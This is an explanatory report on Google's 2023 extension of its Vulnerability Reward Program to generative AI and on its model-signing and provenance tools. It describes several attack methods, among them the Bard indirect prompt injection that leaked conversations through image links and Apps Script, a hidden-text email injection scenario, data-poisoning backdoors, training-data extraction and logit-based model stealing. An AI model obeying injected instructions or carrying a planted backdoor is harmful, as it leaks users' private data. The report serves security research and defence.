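# Google's October 2023 extension of its bug bounty to generative AI

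## What did Google announce in October 2023, and why?

Google's Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) is a family of bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who privately report a security flaw in a product to its maker. On 26 October 2023 Google published rules that extended the programme to attacks on its generative AI products, meaning software that writes text or makes images on request, such as the chatbot Bard (renamed Gemini in 2024). Google listed the attacks in a table and marked each one either "in scope", and so eligible for a reward, or "out of scope". On the same day Google released prototype tools for signing AI models and recording how developers built them.

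Google announced the extension in two posts. Laurie Richardson, vice president for trust and safety, and Royal Hansen, vice president for privacy, safety and security engineering, gave the company's reasons on its main blog. The table appeared on the security blog, in a post that Google (2023) described as giving more details "for the first time". Google had already been telling researchers for months that it would pay for flaws in its AI.

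### How Google's bounties work

The VRP has run since November 2010. Under its general rules as of February 2025, it covers almost any Google web service that handles reasonably sensitive user data, and a flaw qualifies if it substantially affects the confidentiality or integrity of that data. A typical example is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser. A researcher who finds such a flaw, testing only on their own accounts, sends Google a short demonstration and an explanation of how an attacker would use it. Engineers sort the reports and a panel decides the reward. Only the first person to report a previously unknown flaw is paid. Google paid out more than $12 million in 2022 and, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, more than $17 million in 2025.

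In 2018 Google also began paying for reports of what it calls "abuse risks". An ordinary security flaw is a mistake in the software that engineers can fix. An abuse risk is a feature that works as its designers intended but does damage when someone uses it in a way they did not expect. Google's *What is an abuse risk?* gives the example of a social network app that lets people import their contacts to see which friends have joined. If the app doesn't limit lookups, a spammer can keep importing contacts and build a large database of users. The remedy is to keep the feature but set a quota on lookups.

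The Abuse VRP is the branch of the programme that handles these reports. Henson and Hupa (2020) reported in *Announcing new reward amounts for abuse risk researchers* that it had identified more than 750 previously unknown risks by September 2020. They also explained that Google would pay for reports that lead to a change in a product's code, not for those that lead only to the removal of one piece of abusive content. For example, a method for flooding a Google Maps listing with fake reviews that Google's systems miss can earn a reward, but a tip that one restaurant has suspicious ratings cannot.

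Google added its AI criteria to the Abuse VRP, and that programme's existing practices shaped them. Staff first decide whether a report describes a security vulnerability, a significant abuse risk or neither. Abuse risks go to specialists in the Trust and Safety team, who look for a clear victim and for harm that an attacker could repeat at scale or that affects people's privacy. Google warns researchers that an attack affecting only the attacker's own experience will most likely not qualify. This is probably a large part of why Google declined to pay for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce forbidden content in the user's own session, where there is no one else to harm.

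### From May to October 2023

The earliest record of an AI bounty is an entry on Google's news page for bug hunters, dated 16 May 2023, announcing that the company's chatbot was eligible under the Abuse VRP. Google has evidently edited the entry since then. It calls the chatbot Gemini, a name it did not yet have, and refers readers to a list of qualifying AI flaws that Google published only in October. The entry is therefore useful for its date, but its wording is poor evidence of what researchers learned in May.

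Google signalled the extension more clearly on 8 June, when it introduced its Secure AI Framework, a set of six broad principles for protecting AI systems. It listed five steps it was already taking, including expanding its bounties to "reward and incentivize research around AI safety and security". Axios reported the plan in *Google lays out its vision for securing AI*. Neither Google's notice nor the Axios story gave any rules or amounts.

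In July Google published the work from which the rules would come. A red team is a group of friendly hackers who play the part of an attacker, and Google had set one up for AI. Fabian and Crisp (2023), in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, described the six kinds of attack that the company thought real adversaries were most likely to try:

- prompt attacks
- extraction of training data
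- backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that a chosen input sets off
- adversarial examples, meaning inputs altered so that a model misreads them
- poisoning of training data
- theft of the model

The October table has five categories because Google folded backdoors and data poisoning into one. The scope of the bounty rests on Google's own simulated attacks and threat intelligence. In *Findings from our AI Red Team's first report (Q&A)*, an interview with Google Cloud's security chief, Venables (2023), Hansen cautioned that some of these attacks may have no simple fix. That is awkward because the programme rewards reports that lead to a code change.

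On 21 July 2023, Google and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The fourth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". Companies could meet it by setting up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who responsibly disclose weaknesses, or by adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty, as Google chose to do.

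The October programme offered both more and less than Google had promised in that text. The commitment applied to "systems within scope", and a note at the head of the document limited promises about particular models to those more powerful overall than any then released, including Google's own PaLM 2. Read strictly, the commitment did not require Google to offer bounties on the Bard of 2023, but Google did so anyway. However, the clause's only example of a weakness is "unsafe behaviors", and Google's rules paid nothing for much of what an ordinary reader would call unsafe behaviour in a chatbot, such as producing harmful content when a user pushes it to. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether the programme met the commitment. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), which carried the Associated Press report, noted that the commitments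 on outside oversight did not specify who would hold the companies accountable.

In August 2023, more than 2,000 people probed language models from several companies at a public event sponsored by the White House at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. Alongside it, Google ran a smaller hackathon in which 30 experienced bug hunters tested its public AI products in more technical depth. Google's *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI* (2023), a progress statement issued in September, gives both figures. Under the fourth commitment, Google reported that it had already "expanded" its bounty to cover AI systems. It did not specify which AI reports it would pay for until it published the table of 26 October.

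The July commitments may well have hurried along the bounty's detailed rules, but the idea cannot have begun with them, because Google had announced the expansion six weeks before it made them. Google's staff have still tended to present the bounty as a product of the White House meeting. *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products*, which Crisp and Keller wrote with two colleagues in December 2023, called it part of the effort to carry out the commitments.

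### The reasons Google gave

Richardson and Hansen (2023), in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, began with the usual argument for bug bounties, which is that outside researchers, rather than the companies that make the products, discover some of the biggest vulnerabilities. Google's own history supports this well. Although the company already had an AI red team and reviewed each product before launch, reports to the Abuse VRP had still revealed hundreds of risks that Google had not known about.

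Google next argued that generative AI raises different concerns from traditional digital security, so it needed to rethink how to categorise and report bugs. It named unfair bias, model manipulation and "misinterpretations of data (hallucinations)", hallucination being the usual word for a model's confident false statements. This is the weakest part of Google's case, because only model manipulation is among the attacks it agreed to reward. The table it published the same day put hallucinations out of scope and did not list bias. Google did have another channel for complaints about content, and there is a reasonable argument that a bounty is a poor tool for collecting them, since anyone can get a false statement from a chatbot in a few minutes and the panel would receive too many reports to handle. But in that case, bias and hallucination are reasons for other work at Google and hardly for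 this bounty.

Richardson and Hansen's last reason was that they expected researchers to submit more bugs if everyone could see what was in scope. This is plausible because researchers hunt for flaws without knowing whether they will be paid, and someone choosing between Google's chatbot and another company's website will want to know beforehand whether a successful attack counts. Published criteria also deter people from sending reports that Google would reject, so the rules can be useful even if the total number of reports doesn't rise.

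### What a report was worth

Neither post of 26 October listed reward amounts. Google wrote that rewards would depend on the severity of the attack and the type of target, and linked to the programme's reward table. Because the AI criteria belonged to the Abuse VRP, the relevant rules are probably Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which as of March 2025 based rewards on a report's impact and probability.

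| | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| **Medium probability** | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| **Low probability** | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Public credit only |

(The odd sums are an old hacker joke: 1337 and 31337 are ways of spelling "elite" in digits.)

Impact covers the harm to users, such as privacy violations or financial loss, and the number of people at risk. Probability depends on what the attacker needs beforehand, such as a guess at the victim's ID or access to the victim's account, and on how likely the victim is to notice.

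In a hypothetical case, a researcher finds that an email can hide instructions in white text on a white background. When the recipient asks Google's assistant to summarise the inbox, the model treats the hidden text as a command and forwards private messages to the attacker. This is a prompt injection, meaning text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Google listed such attacks as in scope when the victim cannot see them and they change the victim's account or assets. The impact is high because private mail leaks and everyone who uses the assistant with email is exposed. The probability is arguably high too, because the attacker needs only an email address and the victim sees nothing odd. The report would therefore fall in the top left cell of the reward table, worth up to $13,337.

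If the trick works only when the attacker already has access to a folder that the victim shares, the probability drops to medium and the reward to between $3,133.70 and $5,000. If, in addition, the hidden text can only mark a message as read, the impact is low and the researcher gets $100 to $500, less than a twenty-fifth of the maximum for technically much the same discovery. Google based rewards on the harm an attacker could do with a flaw, so a clever way of confusing a model earned little if it could do little harm.

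The panel could depart from the grid by paying more for an unusually clever or severe finding, paying less where the victim had to do something unusual, or treating several related reports as one. Google's *Bonus Awards Rules* also extended the company's occasional percentage bonuses to abuse reports, starting in September 2023. A 50% bonus, for example, would add $500 to a $1,000 reward.

The March 2025 reward grid was very probably already in place in October 2023. Henson and Hupa announced in 2020 that the top reward for abuse risks was rising from $5,000 to $13,337, with up to $5,000 for reports of medium to high impact and probability. SecurityWeek (2020) reported that the same change set a reward of $1,337 for low impact and high probability. The new amounts all match the March 2025 grid, so the rewards could have been different in October 2023 only if Google changed them after 2020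 and then changed them back.

Crouse (2023), in *Google Offers Bug Bounties for Generative AI Security Vulnerabilities*, gave the range of possible rewards as $100 to $31,337. But that maximum belongs to the general VRP, which sets rewards for ordinary security flaws by the kind of access they give and the sensitivity of the application. It dates from March 2017, when Google raised its reward for remote code execution in its most sensitive services, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers $31,337 for RCE Vulnerabilities*. Remote code execution lets an attacker run commands on the company's servers. TechRadar's *Google adds generative AI threats to its bug bounty program* correctly attributed the figure to the VRP "more broadly". In July 2024, Google raised the general program's top standard reward to $101,010, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals major increase in bug bounty rewards*.

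An ordinary security flaw in an AI product could in principle have earned $31,337 in 2023. Google's AI criteria included a catch-all line for any bug that clearly qualified as a security or abuse issue, and its staff sorted security vulnerabilities from abuse risks at the start. A flaw that let an attacker run commands on the servers behind a chatbot would have fallen under the general reward table, as would a broken permission check that exposed other people's conversations. Fabian and Crisp had expected most real attacks on AI systems to be of this "run-of-the-mill" sort.

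For attacks peculiar to AI, $13,337 is the better figure, but the boundary between the two reward tables was unclear. The general rules of February 2025 had no line for AI, and Google published no list showing which of its AI attack scenarios belonged to which table. The theft of model weights, the numbers that determine what a model does, could plausibly have fallen under either. Google's phrase "the type of target" did not resolve this, since only the general table sorts rewards by target. Google removed the ambiguity only in October 2025, when *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate AI programme with "unified abuse and security reward tables".

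## Which attacks did Google agree to pay for?

The table that Google published on 26 October 2023 sorted attacks on AI into five categories and ended with some general rules. The Abuse VRP still used the same table in March 2025. In condensed form, it reads:

| Category | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt attacks** | Injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account or assets; injections into tools whose output decides something that directly affects users; extraction of a model's initial instructions, if they contain sensitive information | Jailbreaks, hallucinations and other forbidden or false content in the user's own session |
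| **Training data extraction** | Reconstructing sensitive, non-public training data | Reconstructing public or non-sensitive data |
| **Manipulating models** | Backdoors and data poisoning, if the model's output changes a victim's account or data | The same attacks without that effect |
| **Adversarial perturbation** | Inputs that reliably make a security control misclassify something, to an attacker's advantage | Wrong outputs with no plausible route to harming Google or its users |
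| **Model theft** | Extracting the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model | Inexact extraction, or extraction from a model that isn't confidential |
| **Anything else** | Bugs that clearly qualify as security or abuse issues | Known issues, copyright complaints, and harm already possible with other tools |

Most of the attacks in the middle column harm someone other than the person typing the prompt. The main exceptions expose something Google wants to keep secret, such as a model's weights. A researcher could usually guess whether Google would pay for an attack by asking who it would harm.

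### Prompt attacks

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing an attacker's instructions in that text. The injection is indirect when the attacker hides them in a document or message that the model processes for its user.

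In September 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger, working with Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake, found that an indirect injection could make Bard leak a user's conversation. Google had recently given the chatbot access to people's email and documents. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, Rehberger's own account, describes an attack with four steps:

1. The attacker writes a Google Doc that contains instructions for the model and shares it with the victim, whose consent is not needed.
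2. The victim uses Bard in a way that makes it read the document.
3. Bard follows the instructions and includes an image link in its answer, with words from the earlier conversation inserted into the link's address.
4. The victim's browser tries to load the image automatically, which sends the address, and the words in it, to the attacker.

Google had a defence against the last step, because Bard's web page could load images only from certain addresses, including Google's own. Rehberger bypassed this with Google Apps Script, which lets anyone run small programs at a Google address. The attacker's program saved whatever it received in another Google Doc.

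Rehberger reported the flaw on 19 September 2023. On 19 October, after Rehberger asked about progress before a conference talk, Google confirmed that it had fixed the problem, but it was unclear how. Bard still displayed images and the list of permitted addresses had not changed, so Rehberger inferred that Google now filtered what the model could put into a link. Such a filter would block this way of getting data out, but Bard could still follow instructions it found in a document. In *Hacking Google Bard*, a post about the case on his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison called such attacks inevitable whenever a system combines access to private data with exposure to untrusted text.

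The Bard leak fits the table surprisingly badly, given that Google published the table a week after confirming the fix. The first line covers hidden injections that "change the state of the victim's account" or assets, but this attack only copied the victim's words. An injection that made the assistant delete an email would easily have qualified. The leak probably belonged under the catch-all line, since exposing a private conversation is an ordinary breach of confidentiality. Google clearly considered it a valid finding, because the company's review of 2023 listed it among the discoveries from a live hacking event. The replacement rules of October 2025 filled the gap by listing data exfiltration, as TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* noted.

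Another of Rehberger's reports suggests that Google paid only for flaws that already put users at risk. Google Colab, a service for writing and running code in a browser, had an AI assistant that could leak data through images in the same way. At the time, Google did not feed the contents of a user's notebook to the assistant, so an attacker could not plant instructions there. Rehberger expected that to change and reported the leak early. According to Embrace The Red, Google fixed the leak but paid nothing, and later added notebook contents to the prompt. The most likely reason for the refusal is that no attack worked when he reported the leak. If so, the rules gave researchers a reason to hold back a flaw until it became dangerous, though anyone who waited risked losing the reward to someone who reported it first.

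The second kind of prompt attack in scope targets tools that make decisions about people. Google gave no example, but a plausible one is a program that ranks job applications. An applicant could hide text in their application telling the model to rank it first, at the expense of the others.

Google would also pay for extraction of the "preamble", the text that a developer places before the user's first message to tell the model how to behave, but only if the preamble contained sensitive information. A researcher would therefore earn nothing for getting a chatbot to recite instructions about its tone, but could be paid for extracting a password, since that leak could harm Google itself.

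The exclusion of jailbreaks and hallucinations, which critics later disputed, covers content generated "in your own session". It would not apply if a hidden prompt injection made a chatbot give someone else false medical advice, because that attack has a victim. But the attack would change nothing in the victim's account, so a researcher would have had to argue for a reward under the catch-all line.

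### Training data extraction

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and they memorise some passages word for word. In training data extraction, an attacker gets the model to reproduce those passages. In its table, Google mistakenly says this is "also called membership inference", a term researchers use for a different attack.

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines membership inference as determining whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record and learns only whether it was included, whereas extraction gives the attacker the training text itself. Membership inference alone can still do harm. If a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a rare disease, an attacker who learns that someone's record was included also learns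 their diagnosis.

Extracting a passage also proves that it was in the training data, as Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. But membership inference can identify training passages that an attacker can't practically extract. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) showed this with a small model in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They picked the 1,000 passages that their attack rated most likely to be training data, and 713 of them were. They then gave the model the start of each passage and measured how likely it was to produce the rest. Even for the easiest training passage, the chance was about 1 in 100,000 per attempt, so an attacker would need some 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it once. *How much do language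 models memorize?* (2025) reports cases where membership inference scored 0.97 out of a possible 1 while the extraction rate was zero.

The table's detailed lines list only attacks that "reconstruct" data, so despite the label, a researcher who showed only that a private record was in the training set would probably not have qualified for the bounty.

The best-known extraction attack of the period appeared a month after the table. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word endlessly. It eventually began to produce other text instead, some of it copied from its training data. For $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the outputs they tested for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers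 and email addresses.

ChatGPT belongs to OpenAI, so Google's bounty did not apply, but the study shows how hard Google's criterion would be to meet. Because ChatGPT's training data is secret, Nasr and colleagues had to prove that an output was memorised rather than invented by searching for it in nine terabytes of text from public datasets. They counted a match only if at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words) in a row were identical. Everything they could verify, including the phone numbers, was already public in some sense. Google required data that was both sensitive and non-public. Outsiders could most easily prove that about their own private data, and they would first need some reason to think Google had trained on it.

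A more recent result is clearly outside what Google agreed to pay for. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening words of a book, asked them to continue it exactly, and then kept asking for more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word, without a jailbreak. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% after a jailbreak, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 only 4.0%. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less.

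The researchers notified Google DeepMind on 9 September 2025, about a month before Google replaced the 2023 criteria. The finding would not have qualified under those criteria, both because a published novel is public and because Google separately excluded copyright issues. The harm is to the novelist's legal rights, and Google had chosen to handle such complaints outside the bounty.

### Backdoors and data poisoning

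Researchers call the input that sets off a backdoor's hidden behaviour the trigger. An attacker can create a backdoor through data poisoning, by slipping in training examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want, so that the model learns the association. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests can easily miss the backdoor.

Poisoning a large model may take much less data than researchers used to assume. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included documents with normal text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A hundred of these documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more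 than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

Google would pay for a backdoor or poisoning attack only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data. The gibberish backdoor would not qualify, even in one of Google's own chatbots, because it would annoy users without affecting their accounts. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase followed them. That backdoor would not qualify either if the person typing the trigger also wanted the answer. A backdoor that made an email assistant forward the victim's messages would qualify.

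An outsider probably could not have claimed this reward without breaking the rules. Members of Google's AI red team told Help Net Security, in *Google’s AI Red Team*, that some of the attacks they simulate require internal access that outsiders lack. Anyone can put poisoned pages on the public web, but if Google trained a live model on them, the researcher would have damaged a product that other people use. The programme limited researchers to their own accounts and forbade anything disruptive to other users. A legitimate report would more likely describe a gap in how Google protects its training data, or a backdoor that someone else had planted. Hansen told Venables, in *The Prompt*, that traditional security controls on models and systems can help prevent both attacks. The model-signing tools that Google released the same day serve a related purpose.

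However, criminals have tried to poison Gmail's spam filter, which kept learning from new messages. NIST describes several large campaigns around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of emails, hoping to train the filter to let their later ones through.

### Adversarial perturbation

Unlike poisoning, which changes what a model learns, an adversarial perturbation changes only the model's input. A classifier, such as a spam filter, gives each input a score and acts on whether the score is above or below a threshold. An attacker looks for changes to the input that move the score across the threshold but make little difference to a human reader or viewer.

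Google would pay when an attacker could use this to "reliably trigger a misclassification in a security control" and gain from it. Gmail's filter, for example, uses AI to block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and protects more than 1.5 billion inboxes, according to Hansen in the same interview. A method of altering any malicious attachment so that the filter consistently passes it would be in scope. A single spam message that got through would not be, because even a filter that good misses some. A photograph of a cat that an image model labels as a toaster would also be out of scope, unless something important depended on the label.

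This rule is looser than the one for backdoors because it does not require a change to anyone's account. Security controls exist to protect people, so Google could reasonably treat one that reliably fails as dangerous before anyone is harmed.

### Model theft

An attacker can steal a model by breaking into a server and copying the file of weights, or by sending the model many queries and calculating its weights from the answers. Google's table covers both methods, but Google pays only for attacks that extract the "exact architecture or weights" of a confidential model. The architecture is the design of the network, including the number and width of its layers.

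Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested the second method on commercial systems. To choose the next token, a language model first condenses everything it has read into a list of *h* numbers, its hidden state. The last layer multiplies that list by a table of weights, W, to produce a score for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary:

scores = W × hidden state

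The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. In one of Meta's LLaMA models, the vocabulary size *l* is 32,000 and the hidden size *h* is 4,096, so each answer contains 32,000 scores that can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. If an attacker collects the scores for enough random prompts, each new set after the first *h* is a combination of earlier ones, so the attacker can find *h* by counting the independent sets. On the open model Pythia 1.4B, the count stopped growing at 2,048, the model's true width.

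The same scores also reveal most of W. Factorising them as a matrix by a standard method gives W × G, where G is an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. Commercial services did not show customers the full scores, but some showed the probabilities of the top few tokens and let customers raise the score of any token. Carlini and colleagues could rebuild the full list of scores by raising a few tokens at a time into the visible group and comparing them with a fixed reference token.

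"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes how researchers, with OpenAI's permission, recovered the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. Google's PaLM 2 was vulnerable to the same attack. Both companies then changed their services to block it or make it more expensive.

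Whether such an attack would have earned a reward depends on the word "exact". Carlini and colleagues proved that nobody can recover W exactly from a model's scores, at least for the usual kind of language model, because changing W and making an opposite change to the hidden state would leave every score the same. The attacker therefore gets only W × G and cannot find G. The researchers did find the width exactly, but width is only one part of an architecture, and they saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer.

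On a strict reading of the table, the attack was out of scope. This interpretation was never tested, because most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind. A panel could have decided otherwise, since the table's description of model theft refers to stealing "details about a model", and the Abuse VRP normally rewards findings that lead Google to change a product, as this one did. Excluding the attack would seem to work against the bounty's aim of uncovering weaknesses early.

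The requirement for exactness nearly rules out theft by query. According to NIST, researchers have shown that exact extraction of machine-learning models is impossible, and attackers instead aim for a different model that performs similarly. Carlini and colleagues describe a possible exception. Companies often store weights in rounded form, and in principle only one choice of G would give properly rounded values, though finding it may be impractical. To earn this reward, a researcher would usually have had to find a way to copy the file.

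### The general rules

The catch-all line let researchers report issues outside the five categories. Three exclusions applied to all reports. Google would not pay for issues it already knew about, which is usual in bug bounties. It sent copyright complaints to a separate channel, as it did with false or offensive content. And it would not pay for using AI to do something harmful that was "already possible with other tools".

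Google gave two examples of that last exclusion. One was using a model to find a vulnerability in open-source software that publicly available analysis tools could already find. The other was getting an answer to a harmful question when the answer was already online. The reasoning is that the AI product adds nothing to what an attacker could do without it.

The exclusion makes sense for a single fact that anyone can look up, but it is less convincing when the model greatly reduces the skill or time needed. If someone with no training uses a chatbot to find flaws in hundreds of programs, they are doing what only experts with weeks to spare could do before. The Abuse VRP had always treated scale as a danger in itself, as with unlimited contact lookups. The AI criteria did not explain how to weigh that concern against the exclusion, so the reward panel had to decide.

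## How did Google propose to protect the supply chain of AI models?

Google's bounty covered its own products, but the tools it released the same day were for people who download models trained by others. A company that wants a chatbot can take a free model from a hosting site such as Hugging Face, which holds more than two million of them according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). A model's supply chain is everything used to make it and deliver it to the user, including the training data, the code, any earlier model it was built on, and the hosting site.

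Google argued on its security blog that using a model means trusting every part of it, as with any other program. Many model files can run arbitrary code on the computer that loads them, so they can carry ordinary malware. Someone who alters a model's weights can also make it leak data or spread falsehoods, and Google warned that inspecting the model is not enough to detect this. It concluded that users need trustworthy information about who made a model and how. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an article by the security vendor Semgrep, reported that as of July 2026 there were still no tools that could reliably detect tampering or backdoors.

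### PoisonGPT

Google's post named only one tampered model, PoisonGPT, a demonstration by the startup Mithril Security in July 2023. *PoisonGPT* describes how Huynh and Hardouin took GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and used a technique called ROME to rewrite a single fact in its weights. Their version gave Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but otherwise behaved much as before. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

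To show that testing would not catch the change, they ran both models on a benchmark called ToxiGen and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence, because ToxiGen is about hateful language and nobody would expect an edit about the moon to affect it. But their broader point is sound, since a hosting site can't write a test question for every fact that an attacker might change.

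PoisonGPT shows that such a model is easy to make, but not that it would fool many people. According to the AI Incident Database, the fake page said that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but did not reveal that the model was rigged. Mithril also had a commercial interest, as it was developing a tool for proving where models come from.

### Signing a model

A digital signature lets anyone check who released a file and whether it has changed since. Traditionally the publisher signs with a secret key and has to guard it for years, because a thief who copies the key can sign anything in the publisher's name. Sigstore, a set of open-source tools, avoids this by creating a new key for each signature and linking it to an ordinary account login. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes how this works for a model:

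1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does. The software lists all the hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher logs in through a service such as GitHub, which issues an OpenID Connect token, a digital statement of who has logged in.
3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that links this identity to a newly created key. The certificate lasts about ten minutes.
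4. The software signs the manifest with the key and throws the key away.
5. Sigstore records the signature in a public log.
6. Before loading the model, the user's software checks that the signature is valid, that it comes from the identity the user expects and that it is in the log. It also hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

Red Hat tried this on a small IBM model. The check succeeded at first and failed after they deleted one configuration file.

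The log helps prove that the publisher signed within the ten minutes, and it lets publishers watch for signatures they did not make. The design depends on certificates being unusable after they expire. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on 3 December 2026, describes a flaw that broke this assumption. Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key for which one fixed signature is valid for every message. With a single stolen login token, an attacker could get a certificate for that key and sign new files as the victim indefinitely. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day.

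Google wrote that signatures would make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, because a tampered model would either fail the check or be traceable to the attacker. This overstates how well signatures would have worked against PoisonGPT itself. Mithril published its own copy of EleutherAI's model under a similar name, without altering the original, and could have signed that copy from its own account. The check would have passed for any user who told the software to expect the lookalike publisher, and a user who overlooked the missing letter in the name once may well overlook it again. Tracing the attacker helps only after somebody has noticed the attack, and it may lead only to a throwaway email account.

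### Recording how a model was made

Users can learn from a signature who released a model, but not how they made it. To provide that information, Google proposed using SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for protecting and recording how developers build software. A build turns source code into a finished program, usually using other people's code, known as dependencies. A build platform that follows SLSA protects the build from tampering and issues provenance, a signed record of what it built and from which inputs.

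Google proposed treating model training like a software build. Training turns input data into weights, so the data is a dependency, as is any existing model that the developer started from. A model's provenance would record which platform ran the training, the code and datasets it used, and the hashes of the files it produced. Google expected this to expose some attacks that signing doesn't detect, such as tampering with the training process. Developers could also use the provenance to look up which models they need to retrain when someone finds a flaw in a training framework.

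An outsider can check the record for an ordinary program by repeating the build and seeing whether it produces the same file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites tests in which this worked for over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux. Huynh and Hardouin point out that this check is practically impossible for a large model, because randomness in the hardware and software changes the resulting weights and repeating the training would often cost too much. Users therefore have to trust whoever issued the model's record.

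### Two attacks compared

Suppose a hospital downloads a model that summarises patients' notes. The laboratory that trained it has signed it and published its provenance.

In one scenario, an intruder breaks into the hosting site after the release and swaps the weights for a version that leaves out allergies. The signature check then fails because the new file has a different hash. It also fails if the intruder signs the replacement from another account, because the identity is wrong. If the intruder deletes the signature, the hospital is safe only if its software refuses unsigned models. To pass the check, the intruder would have to take over the laboratory's account, and even then the laboratory could find the unfamiliar signature in the public log. If the hospital also requires provenance, the intruder would have to forge a record from the training platform too.

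In the other scenario, an attacker plants a few hundred documents on the web that create a backdoor, and the laboratory unknowingly trains on them. The laboratory then signs the model. Nobody alters it after its release, so the hospital has exactly the model that the laboratory made, and the signature check succeeds. The provenance is also accurate and lists the poisoned dataset as an input. If someone later discovers that this version of the dataset is poisoned, the hospital can use the provenance to look up whether its model is affected, which it could not learn from the signature alone.

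Something similar happened in December 2024 to Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the project's own release process published the first malicious releases with valid signed records. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen access token, and those releases had no such records. The difference helped investigators work out how each release had been published, but a user who checked the records would still have accepted the first batch.

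Neither tool can show that the training data was sound or that the laboratory was honest about it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats every signature as a claim that users believe only if they trust the signer. Because the signature identifies who made the claim, users can stop trusting that signer if the claim proves false.

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) suggested a way to make claims about data easier to test. A developer would publish a cryptographic commitment to its training set, which works like a sealed envelope. The developer could later prove that a particular document was or was not in the set without revealing the rest, which could help settle a copyright dispute, for example. But the researchers acknowledged that the commitment alone would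 not prove that the developer had trained on the committed data.

### What Google released in 2023

On 26 October 2023, Google released a tool for signing models and "experimental SLSA provenance support for smaller ML models". Richardson and Hansen described them as the "first prototypes". For provenance, Google suggested training the model on an existing build service, such as GitHub Actions, if it did not need GPUs or TPUs, the specialised chips used to train large models. Practically every modern chatbot and image generator needs such chips, so the provenance tool was of little use for the kind of AI that the bounty covered.

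Google acknowledged that signing a model would not resolve every question about it. It wrote that SLSA needed no special extensions for machine learning, but also that SLSA needed more work to describe datasets and pretrained models properly. Those are a model's most important inputs, so this caveat largely undercuts the claim that no extensions were needed.

Google also wanted training frameworks to sign models when saving them and check the signatures when loading them, and it wanted hosting sites to put a badge on signed models. It also intended to make signing work for large language models.

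### Progress since then

Signing now works for very large models. Google developed the signing tool further with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), and released version 1.0 on 4 April 2025. Meiklejohn and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, timed it on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is almost 2.3 terabytes. Hashing and signing took about 32 minutes, nearly all of it for hashing. A 14-gigabyte model took 1.4 seconds.

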